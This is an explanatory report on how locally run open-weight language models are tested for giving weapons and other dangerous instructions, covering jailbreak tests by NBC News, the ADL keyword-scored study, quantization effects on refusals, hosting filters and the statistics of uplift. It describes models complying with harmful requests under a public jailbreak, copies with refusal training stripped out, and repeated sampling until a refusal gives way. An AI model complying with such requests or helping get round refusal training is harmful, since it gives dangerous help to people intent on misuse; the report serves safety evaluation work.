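# Testing whether a locally run language model gives dangerous technical instructions, and what the tests show

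## Local models, refusals and the meaning of uplift

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece. Its output depends on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. The best-known chatbots run on their developers' servers, and the public uses them over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. Open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

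People run language models locally for privacy or to work offline, among other reasons. Some have also asked these models for help with a weapon to see what would happen. Hobbyists have done this with a single prompt, and researchers with thousands. Researchers have also run trials in which people attempt a task with or without a model. All these tests bear on whether the model makes a person more able to cause harm, but the simplest ones record only whether the model answers, which is quite different from measuring that effect.

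Releases of this kind are often called "open source", though they are usually less open than the term implies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most leave out the training data and pipeline. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, classes Apertus and Olmo as fully open because their weights, data and code are public, and Llama 3.3 as open-weight only. The difference matters little for misuse, since a person who wants answers needs only the weights. It matters more that release is irreversible, because a developer can open a closed model later but nobody can recall weights that others have already copied.

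### What running a model locally involves

A local model runs on the user's own machine, with no provider that filters the conversation, logs it or can withdraw access. The user downloads a weights file and a program that loads it. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) describes one popular program, Ollama, which sets up a small server on the user's computer and passes prompts to the model through it. A short text file, called the model file, holds the settings.

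The weights file is usually a quantized version of the original, which stores each number at lower precision. Going from 16 bits per number to about 4 shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size. The model also loses some ability, which can make test results harder to interpret. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), by an unfunded researcher, tested five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on the author's own hardware. Wherever the paper records a model's precision, it is 4-bit. The author concedes that quantization may explain part of the models' failure to understand the more unusual prompts.

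Two settings matter as well. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the software places before the user's message, for instance to give the model a role or a set of rules. A hosted chatbot normally comes with one that the provider wrote; a local user can write another or leave it out. The sampling temperature governs how much chance enters the output. At each step the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

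pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature. When T is close to zero, the model nearly always picks the token with the highest score. At higher values it picks less likely tokens more often, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) used a temperature of 0.7 with no system prompt and gave each request to each model three times. *Quad-State* kept each model's default settings and sampled every prompt once.

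Even a limit on answer length can affect the result. The *Quad-State* researcher asked three of the five models to stay within 75 words, to save computing time, whereas Bugaud allowed up to 2,048 tokens. A 75-word answer cannot hold much technical detail, even if the model complies with the request. A tester who reports only the model's name therefore leaves out much of what produced the result.

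### What fits on a home computer

The main constraint on the size of model a person can run locally is the graphics card's memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the memory needed in August 2025. The card must hold the model's weights, which take about 0.54 bytes per parameter in a typical 4-bit version, plus working memory for the conversation (about 6.6 gibibytes, or GiB, under Epoch AI's assumptions) and some 2 GiB of overhead. A gaming card sold as 24 gigabytes has about 22.4 GiB available, so it can run a model of up to roughly 27 billion parameters. A 32-gigabyte card can run one of up to about 40 billion.

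| Parameters | Memory for the weights alone | Where the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | about 4.5 GiB | 24 GB gaming card, with room to spare |
| 27 billion | about 13.6 GiB | 24 GB gaming card, just |
| 40 billion | about 20 GiB | 32 GB gaming card |
| 70 billion | about 35 GiB | no single gaming card |
| 2.8 trillion | about 1,400 GiB | data-centre servers |

The bottom row is Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from July 2026. It uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all the parameters normally have to be in memory. The weights alone would fill the memory of nearly fifty of the larger gaming cards. Home users can exceed these limits by moving part of a model into ordinary memory or by quantizing it more harshly, but Epoch AI notes that this reduces speed or quality.

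A "locally run" model can run on data-centre hardware rather than a home computer. *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model* (2026) describes a harmless scientific use of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, run through Ollama on a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory. By Epoch AI's calculations, a 4-bit model of that size is about the largest that a 24-gigabyte gaming card can hold.

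Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models that run on a single gaming card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers tend to tune small models for particular benchmarks and that the practical gap may be longer. For the best open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. The two figures apply to different machines and different users. Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and modifying these models takes serious computing power and skill. A headline about Kimi K3 is therefore poor evidence of what somebody can do with a gaming computer.

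### Refusal training and provider filters

Two kinds of safeguard can keep a model from giving dangerous help. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, and its effect is stored in the weights, so it is included in every downloaded copy. Provider filters are separate programs on a provider's servers that check the model's inputs and outputs, and the provider can also close accounts. A downloaded model comes without these provider protections. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that businesses may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted products. The card also reports the company's own tests for dangerous capability.

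The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran closed American models with the system-level safeguards switched off for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), to measure the most the models could do. The public versions keep those safeguards on.

Bugaud tested five open-weight models locally, then put the same scenarios to five closed models through GitHub's Copilot tool. On 22 prompts, Copilot returned an empty reply three times in a row, which Bugaud counted as silent refusals. A content filter also rejected further requests to one of the models before they got an answer. Someone running a model locally encounters neither. Comparing a hosted chatbot with a local model therefore means comparing a whole product with a bare model, and Bugaud warns that the closed-model figures describe the deployed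 product.

Refusal training is therefore the only safeguard left once a model is on somebody's own machine. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release, and their admission has some force because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes open-weight models itself. Refusal training can also be removed. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counted over 6,000 altered copies on the hosting site Hugging Face in 2026, against about 600 in 2024.

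### From an answer to a harm

In testing, a refusal is a response that declines the request and supplies none of the content. Compliance is a response that supplies at least part of the content, whether or not it is correct. Many responses warn the user or formally decline, then give the content anyway. This is called hedged compliance, and it counts as compliance because the user still gets the content.

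Compliance is a long way from harm. An argument that leads from one to the other has to establish five separate claims:

1. The model answers.
2. The answer is correct and complete.
3. The answer adds to what the person could otherwise find.
4. The person can carry it out.
5. Harm follows.

A harmless example shows the gaps between getting instructions from a model and completing a task because of them. Suppose somebody with no experience asks a local model how to replace the clutch in an old car, and it produces twenty confident steps. One of them may be wrong, or a necessary step may be missing. The steps may be right but only repeat a workshop manual that any search would have turned up. Even with perfect instructions, the person may lack the tools, or the feel for when a bolt is tight enough. Somebody who can do the job may also lose interest halfway.

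Each claim needs its own evidence, and the probability that all five hold cannot be higher than the probability of the least likely one. If each claim had a 50% chance of holding given the claims before it, all five would hold about 3% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probabilities for a real weapon. Even a small probability can still be worrying, because a published model reaches many people and the harm may be very large. But a test that shows only that the model answers provides no evidence for the other four claims.

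The chain covers technical instructions and the harm that results from following them. It leaves out other routes to harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a disturbed person.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) broke the argument up in a similar way in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which proposed a framework for judging the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what existing technology already makes possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps: specify the threat, analyse the existing risk, analyse the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, judge how hard it is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier work, they found that researchers had covered different subsets of the steps under different assumptions,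 which explained part of their disagreement. Similarly, in disputes about local models, one side often points out that the model answered while the other replies that the material was already on the internet, and both may be right.

### Uplift as a quantity

Uplift is the change in a person's chance of completing a task that is due to having the model. Write p₀ for the success rate without the model and p₁ for the success rate with it. There are two ways to express the change:

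difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

If 10% of people succeed without the model and 15% with it, the uplift can be given as a difference of 5 percentage points or a ratio of 1.5. A rise from 0.1% to 0.15% has the same ratio, but it adds only one success in every 2,000 attempts, compared with one in every 20 for the rise from 10% to 15%. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is undefined. Estimating the number of additional successes requires the difference and an estimate of how many people will try.

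A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, either with a model or without one, so researchers compare groups, preferably randomly assigned ones. A difference between the groups could still be due to chance. If 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 15 of 100 succeed with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +14 percentage points, which is compatible with no uplift or even with the model lowering the success rate.

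The result also depends on what people achieve without the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes the usual trial, in which one group has AI tools and a control group has basic internet access. It adds that search engines now build AI into their results, so the control group may get some of the same help and the trial may understate what AI contributes.

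Measuring the uplift from an open-weight release also requires choosing what to compare it with. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk against existing alternatives, which include closed models as well as older technologies. A new model might give a large uplift over a search engine and almost none over an open-weight model released four months earlier. Both figures would be correct, but the report warns that many small increases in risk, each acceptable compared with the last, can add up to a substantial risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

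### Two uses of the word

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects leading organisations' definitions of "uplift" and finds that they contradict one another. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The British institute limits the term to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks without defining how to measure it. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it has, it has meant a change in performance from one version of a model to the next, which involves no people.

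The most important distinction in tests of local models is between uplift to a person and extra information in a text. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses "uplift" in the first sense and examines how an AI system changes what participants do at the bench. It also argues that such studies should describe these changes in detail rather than seek a single yes-or-no result, a view that fits poorly with the strict statistical thresholds in *Principles and Guidelines*. Other reports use the word in the second sense. In the counter-terrorism benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, for example, nobody attempts the task. A grader compares a model's response with what a web search returns and records "uplift" if the response contains more.

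When a grader finds information in a model's answer that is not already online, this is evidence that the answer adds something and, if the grader also checks accuracy, that it is correct. It does not show that anyone can use the answer. An answer can also help a person without containing anything new, by organizing scattered material or explaining a step the person had misunderstood. A comparison of texts would score that answer at zero, while a trial with people could find a real improvement.

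## Informal tests by hobbyists, reporters and campaign groups

The simplest test of a local model takes an afternoon. Someone downloads a model, asks it a few alarming questions and reports the worst reply. The tester need not set the number of questions in advance and can reword or repeat any question the model refuses, which makes a dramatic result more likely. Suppose a model answers one dangerous request in ten, and each try is independent. A person who tries 20 times then has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. Readers who see only that answer cannot tell whether the model answers such requests occasionally or every time.

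Many forum posts claim that a local model gave dangerous instructions. In *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions*, a thread started by return2ozma on the forum site Lemmy, one user claimed that a downloaded "uncensored" Llama readily explained how to make a weapon. Another replied that a web browser would do just as well. Readers can't check the claim because the user didn't give the exact model, settings, question or model's answer. An "uncensored" model is also normally an altered copy, so an answer would be unsurprising and would reveal little about Llama as Meta released it.

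### The NBC News test

The thread took its title from NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), which reported a much larger version of the same exercise that October. The reporters focused on four OpenAI models. Two of them, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, were available in ChatGPT, and the other two, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, are open-weight. With each harmful query, the reporters sent a jailbreak, text that leads a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. According to the *oss-20b* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the jailbreak was already public. NBC News withheld the wording because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the weakness in several of the models.

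The two open-weight models gave clear instructions 243 times out of 250 (97.2%). The jailbreak worked 93% of the time on o4-mini and 49% on GPT-5-mini. The reporters also tried it on GPT-5, then ChatGPT's flagship model, which refused in all 20 tests. The sample is small, so a model that answers one request in ten would still have about a 12% chance of refusing all 20.

These figures don't separate open models from closed ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, which ran on the company's own servers, answered almost as often as the two downloadable models. NBC News also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All four declined, including Llama, which is an open-weight family. The test measured whether one particular jailbreak worked on each model, and a different jailbreak might have produced a different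 ranking.

The reporters' queries ranged from poisons to defrauding a bank, so not all of the 243 answers were about weapons. The reporters published no breakdown of the answers by subject or between the two open-weight models.

The most informative part of the report is its only check on the quality of the answers. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, read ten answers that gpt-oss-120b had given to questions about bioweapons. They often included individual steps that looked correct, some of them technically advanced, but the steps seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together. All ten answers could count as compliance, even though a person who followed them would probably fail. The evidence is thin because one specialist read only ten answers from one model, and the report does not explain how the ten were chosen.

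Batalis also said that scientists publish detailed methods so that others can repeat their work, and that a search engine finds the same material. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, agreed that such information had long been online. He was more concerned that a chatbot gives anyone a personal tutor who can explain it. The test cannot settle this disagreement because nobody in it tried to learn or carry out anything.

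### The Anti-Defamation League study

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a more systematic test, *The Safety Divide*, in December 2025. Researchers ran 10 prompts 10 times each on 17 open models, which gave 1,700 responses. The models included gpt-oss-20b and versions of Gemma, Phi, Llama and Qwen. Several prompts concerned antisemitic material such as Holocaust denial. Others asked about explosives or home-made guns and silencers, or asked for the addresses of synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops. The researchers wrote the prompts to resemble what a savvy but non-technical user might try, so some included a pretext, such as a research report.

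Software scored the responses by searching for words and phrases. "I can't help with that" counted towards the refusal rate, R. "For educational purposes only" counted towards the evasion rate, E, which was meant to catch models that work around their own rules. Words such as "weapon" and "bomb" counted towards the harmful-content rate, H. A guardrail score then combined the three:

score = w₁R + w₂(1 − E) + (1 − w₁ − w₂)(1 − H)

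The Anti-Defamation League varied the weights in its score by prompt, so that refusal counted most for the most dangerous requests. Among the open models it ranked, Phi-4 scored highest, at 0.84, and Gemma-3 scored lowest, at 0.57.

The formula's obvious weakness is that it gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, because R = 1 and E = H = 0 produce that score whatever the weights. gpt-oss-20b refused nearly every prompt and scored 0.99. The researchers treated it as an outlier and left it out of most of their results, arguing that a safe model should also engage with users and redirect them.

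The prompt about home-made guns and silencers produced harmful content most often, in 68% of responses. This category was broad and included advice on buying a gun as well as building one. The prompt about synagogues and gun shops produced harmful content 44% of the time, but the addresses and opening hours were usually wrong, as were nearly all of the addresses from Gemma-3. ADL argues that the real concern is that the models supply such information at all. That is a fair criticism of their refusal training, but wrong addresses are poor evidence that the models would help an attacker.

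Keyword searches also misclassify some responses. A reply that warns against building a weapon can be flagged because it contains the word "weapon", while useful instructions can be missed because they contain no word on the list. The researchers reduced these errors by choosing unambiguous terms and having people review responses, but they accept that some may remain.

They acknowledge that their sample of models was small and unrepresentative, that the prompts covered a narrow range, and that ten runs per prompt may have been too few. They also note that they did not report the temperature, system prompts or other settings, and that they deliberately set a cautious threshold for harm, which readers might disagree with. They did not design the study to be fully reproducible, and they ask readers to treat it as an exploratory case study.

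### One model, opposite results

gpt-oss-20b refused nearly everything in one study, but in the other, it and the larger gpt-oss model together answered nearly everything. The NBC News figure combines the two models' results, which makes little difference to this comparison. Even if gpt-oss-20b received half of the 250 queries and accounted for all seven failures, it would have complied 118 times out of 125, or 94% of the time.

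The jailbreak most likely explains the difference between the ADL and NBC News results. ADL asked for harmful content directly or under a light pretext, which tests how the refusal training works by default. NBC News used a jailbreak to attack that training, then measured the refusals that remained. A model can be very strict by default and still comply with a harmful request that uses a single known jailbreak. The ADL result is the better guide to what a curious or careless user would see, while the NBC News figure is closer to what a determined user would see after finding a jailbreak or downloading an altered copy.

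Results also depend on the subject of the questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares a model called Beam with gpt-oss-120b, sorts harmful requests into 15 categories. The share of requests that gpt-oss-120b refused or redirected ranged from 72% to 95% across the categories. Two testers who each drew questions from a single category could therefore get results more than 20 percentage points apart, even without a jailbreak.

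The choice of scoring method can reverse a test's main finding without any change in the model. GPT-5 refused all 20 requests from NBC News, but ADL, which included two closed models for comparison, found harmful content in 26% of GPT-5's responses and in none from the older GPT-4o. The ADL researchers suggest that this may not mean GPT-5's answers were worse. OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial or high-level answers where GPT-4o would decline, and a keyword list cannot reliably tell a careful general answer from a harmful one. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) scored the same responses with a keyword rule and with a grader model, and the two refusal rates for one version of Mistral 7B differed by 65 percentage points.

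ADL's research on open models has been presented in different ways. ADL's summary opens with the claim that the models "can easily be manipulated" into producing antisemitic and dangerous content, whereas the headline of Gilson's article on the research, *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism*, continues "if you feed them a really elaborate prompt".

### Missing settings: system prompt and temperature

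A tester may report the exact prompts and the scoring method but leave out the model's settings. The NBC News report gives no settings, and ADL lists their absence among its limitations.

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to work at a low, medium or high reasoning level, which is set in the system prompt. At higher levels, the model writes out more reasoning before it answers. Every test of gpt-oss therefore runs at one of these levels, even if the tester didn't choose it. The Beam developers found that giving their model a search tool lowered its refusal rate slightly. They also tried adversarial system and developer prompts, and observed that these may affect refusals more than the search tool does.

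*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often the verdict on a prompt changes when the test is repeated at the same or different temperatures. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt 20 times per model, at four temperatures with five random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts the software's random choices). A grader model marked each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one verdict. At a temperature of zero, the verdict still changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the grader. At a temperature of 1.0, it changed for 13% to 24%.

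A single run of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict as many runs 92.5% of the time across all temperatures, and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. This agreement is higher than the number of changed verdicts might suggest, because the verdict on many prompts changed only once or twice in 20 runs. Obviously dangerous requests may be more predictable, since prompts with words such as "bomb" or "kill" received slightly steadier verdicts than the rest in an exploratory analysis. Verdicts were least stable for requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear that the model should refuse. A single reply that a hobbyist gets to a plain question about weapons is therefore a fair guide to how that model usually responds to that question at those settings, but a poor guide to how it responds to other questions.

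Readers cannot reliably correct for an unreported temperature. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature always made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based models.

### How quantization changes refusals

Home users often run a quantized copy that a third party made after the developer had finished its safety tests. (The gpt-oss models are an exception. OpenAI did their final training with over 90% of the weights already stored at 4.25 bits each, so the standard download is quantized.) Recent measurements show that quantization can make a model refuse either less or more often, so tests of the original model can understate or overstate what home users can get.

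Kadadekar tested 51 versions of six small models, including the originals. The largest model was in the 7-billion-parameter class. The first six formats below are for llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, and the digit in each name is roughly the number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate, in either direction |
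|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 points |

A grader model scored these refusals. The changes stayed small down to Q4_K_M, a common choice for home use, and grew with harsher compression. The AWQ and GPTQ results are much more worrying. In seven of the 11 versions, refusal fell by 12 points or more while the usual measures of text quality held steady or improved, so someone who checked only text quality would have missed the drop.

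Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found a change in the opposite direction. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time and a 4-bit version 34.8%. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Two Qwen models showed no significant change on the same prompts, and neither did an 8-bit version of Llama.

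Kaya then investigated what caused the drop in Llama's compliance. Rounding a weight adds a small error to it. Kaya made versions of the model with random or shuffled errors of the same size, and on average these changed compliance by only about one point. In versions with half or double the real errors, compliance fell roughly in proportion to the size of the errors. The drop therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors, and another way of rounding the same model to 4 bits can have a different effect. The Q4_K_M version of Llama showed no significant overall change, although the verdict changed for 11.5% of individual prompts. Because the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out, they would have little effect on the overall result of a survey of hundreds of prompts, but they could alter the result of a test that uses only one.

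This may explain why the two studies disagree about the same model. Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 points less often after AWQ and 21 points less often after GPTQ. In Kaya's tests, AWQ made no significant difference to the model's compliance, and GPTQ reduced it by about 5 points. The prompts also differed, since Kaya used jailbreaks and Kadadekar used a standard set of harmful requests. Quantization does not always have a large effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives almost identical rates of refusing or redirecting harmful requests at full precision (88.9%), in an 8-bit version (89.7%) and in a 4-bit version (88.5%). A tester who describes a model only as "4-bit" omits the important detail of which file was tested.

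### Hosted and local copies

In many tests of open-weight models, the tester sends prompts to a company that hosts the model, which is quicker than downloading it and needs no graphics card. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, describe how hosted copies with the same model name can differ in their safety filters, quantization and limits on conversation length. They found 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3.1. They did not measure refusals, but other researchers have.

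*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) found the largest gap. It tested Moonshot AI's open-weight model through Moonshot's own service and through another host that did not filter prompts before they reached the model. Moonshot's service refused 70% of harmless prompts, compared with 4% at the other host. For unsafe prompts, the rates were 98% and 86.5%. Most of the harmless prompts that failed at Moonshot returned an empty reply, and Agarwal concludes that the filter had stopped them and that the model itself rarely refuses harmless requests. The comparison is imperfect because the model reasoned before answering only at Moonshot, and one auditor did all the work. Still, a tester who used only Moonshot's service would have greatly overestimated how often the model refuses harmless requests when run without the filter.

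A filter can change refusals a great deal, but changing the serving software may do little by itself. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of how models respond to requests with images attached, ran the same 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on two serving systems, and the results agreed to within 10 percentage points.

Neither ADL nor NBC News makes clear where it ran the gpt-oss models. ADL's researchers used "the API of each model", an interface through which a program sends prompts, but local programs such as Ollama provide one too. The omission probably matters little for the NBC News result, because a hosting company's filter would have lowered the 97.2% compliance rate, so a local copy should have complied about as often or more. A filter could have raised ADL's refusal rate for gpt-oss-20b, but the refusals probably came from the model's weights. ADL quotes the typical refusal,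 a short apology of the kind that models learn in training, whereas the filter on Kimi K3 mostly returned nothing. A person who downloaded gpt-oss-20b and asked it the same questions would therefore probably have been refused too.

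## What one answer can and cannot show

Somebody posts a screenshot in which a local model explains part of how to make a weapon, and readers conclude that the model makes people more dangerous. That conclusion needs the earlier chain of claims from an answer to a harm, plus two more: that the answer is typical of the model, and that a lack of help was holding the person back. Put together, the premises are:

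1. The model gave this answer to this request, with these settings.
2. It would do the same for other people and for similar requests.
3. The answer is correct, and complete enough to act on.
4. A person could not easily get the same help elsewhere.
5. The lack of that help was a large part of what held the person back.
6. The person can carry out the rest, and would.

The screenshot supports only the first claim. If the tester ran the developer's original file, the answer proves that the refusal training failed on that request under those settings. It doesn't prove this for an altered copy whose refusal training has been removed. The answer also disproves the claim that the model never gives such answers, and the developer can use it to look for the weakness. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was the traditional use of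 red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Researchers now increasingly use red teaming to calculate and compare success rates, which requires much stronger evidence.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Expecting the same of future patients is an inference, and calling the new treatment superior is a judgement that should also take account of side effects. Similarly, "the model answered" describes one exchange. "The model answers questions like this" is an inference about exchanges nobody has run, and "the model is dangerous" is a judgement that also depends on premises 3 to 6.

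Judging premise 3 requires a reader who knows the subject, like the biotechnologist who read ten answers for NBC News and doubted that their steps would work together. Premises 4 and 5 appear in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay that examines the biological evidence cited in a policy paper against releasing the most capable open models. It calls them the principle of substitution and the blocker principle, and illustrates the second with the atomic bomb, where the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium rather than learning the physics. Premise 6 is about people, so only research on people can support it. Laboratory trials provide that research for some of the physical work.

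### How far one answer should move a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a single answer should change a reader's mind. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model gives real help, meaning correct instructions that add to what a person could otherwise find. Suppose also that models that give real help answer this kind of question 95% of the time. Models that give none still answer 80% of the time, with something vague, wrong or easy to look up. After one answer, the reader's belief should be:

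P(real help | answer) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.117

The belief rises only from 10% to about 12%, because useless models answer nearly as often as useful ones. The ratio of the two rates, 0.95 / 0.80 or about 1.19, is the likelihood ratio. If it were exactly 1, the answer would not change the belief at all. *Propaganda or Science* objects on the same grounds to research that would produce the same result no matter what is true.

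An answer could count against the model being useful. If the most capable models also had the best refusal training, and answered 40% of the time while the rest answered 80% of the time, one answer would lower the probability that the model is useful from 10% to about 5%. This is plausible, because the NBC News results for GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss models followed that pattern.

Repeating the question helps little. With the original figures, ten answers in a row would raise the belief that the model is useful to 38%, but only if every useful model complied exactly 95% of the time and every useless one exactly 80%. Real models' compliance rates also differ for reasons unrelated to the knowledge they contain, so ten answers mainly show that this model complies often.

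Carefully checking the content of one answer can provide more evidence than collecting many unchecked answers. Suppose a specialist would find the answer correct, complete and hard to obtain elsewhere 60% of the time if the model gives real help, and 5% of the time if it does not. A favourable verdict would then raise the probability that the model gives real help from 10% to 57%.

### What ten tries can rule out

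A tester who gets ten refusals in ten tries may report that the model is safe. Suppose the tries are independent and the model complies with probability p on each one. The chance of ten refusals is (1 − p)¹⁰, and the highest compliance rate that the result leaves open, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten refusals in a row are compatible with a model that answers a quarter of the time. Twenty are compatible with an answer rate of up to 14%, and it would take 299 to bring that limit below 1%.

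Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a bad reaction. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a simple formula that lets researchers choose the confidence level. Raising that level from 95% to 99% raises the limit for ten refusals from 26% to 37%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the 95% limit at 3/n for n tries. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut only for samples above 30. It gives 30% instead of 26% for ten tries, but both methods give about 3% for 100.

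The usual formula for error bars hides the uncertainty altogether. It estimates the standard error of a rate p̂ as:

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

If the model refuses every time, p̂ and its standard error are both 0, so the tester would report a compliance rate of 0%, plus or minus 0. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations with a known true rate. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained that rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. For ten refusals in ten tries, both extend to about 28%, slightly above the earlier figure because they allow for error in both directions.

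Low compliance rates matter because a local user can keep trying without a provider noticing. If a model complies 5% of the time, the chance of at least one answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. In 50 tries it is 92%. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing the success rate of a single try with that of the best of several. The same model scores 5% by the first measure and 40% by the second when it is given ten tries.

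By the same arithmetic, one answer reveals little about how often the model complies. If the tester tried only once, the answer rules out only compliance rates below 5%, at the 95% confidence level. If the tester tried ten times and posted an answer without mentioning the failures, the limit drops to 0.5%, so the model might give such an answer anywhere from once in 200 tries to every time.

All these calculations assume that tries are independent, but ten repetitions of one prompt may not be. Larsen found that at a temperature of zero, a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time, so nine more tries at that setting would add almost nothing. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at a temperature of zero, three at low temperatures and ten when combining results from several temperatures.

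Rewording a question makes the attempts less alike, but ten versions of one question still tend to succeed or fail together. Bowyer and colleagues found that with few questions, the standard correction for such clusters also gives unreliable confidence intervals. A tester who wants to assess a model on a whole subject therefore needs many separate questions, each asked more than once if the temperature is above zero.

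### Refusals from an open-weight model

In the invented example above, a refusal changes the estimated chance of real help more than an answer does. Useful models refuse 5% of the time and useless ones 20%, so one refusal would lower that chance from 10% to about 3%. This might be a reasonable way to assess a hosted chatbot, since ordinary users can't change the model. But the calculation covers only the model as released, and users can modify an open-weight model.

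A refusal shows the effect of refusal training on a request, but not what information the model contains. An altered copy can keep much of that information without the refusals, and people who want dangerous help have good reason to look for one. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed models have a similar weakness when their providers let customers train them further.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to build this into a model of risk. They multiply the expected harm from an AI system by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a hosted service open to the public. For open weights, they allow the factor to exceed 1, because people can copy the model, alter it and build it into other tools. They admit that the values are their own assumptions, so the claim that open weights can increase exposure is more credible than any particular figure.

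If one open-weight model answers every question about weapons, usually wrongly, and another has expert knowledge but refuses to answer any of them, a refusal test would rank the second as safer. Once altered copies of both that no longer refuse are available, the second is more worrying, which the test would not have shown. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal, which other researchers increasingly question. They add that a precise definition can still be useless, such as one that defines a harmful response as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

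Refusal tests still have some value for open-weight models, because some curious or impulsive users of the standard download will give up after a refusal.

### The information step and the rest of the chain

Even a correct answer that adds something new helps with only part of a task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person has a 0.5 chance of getting the information right and a 0.01 chance of completing all the other steps. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%. If a model raises the first chance to 0.9, the overall chance becomes 0.9%, which is one more success per 250 attempts. Even perfect information could not raise it above 1%.

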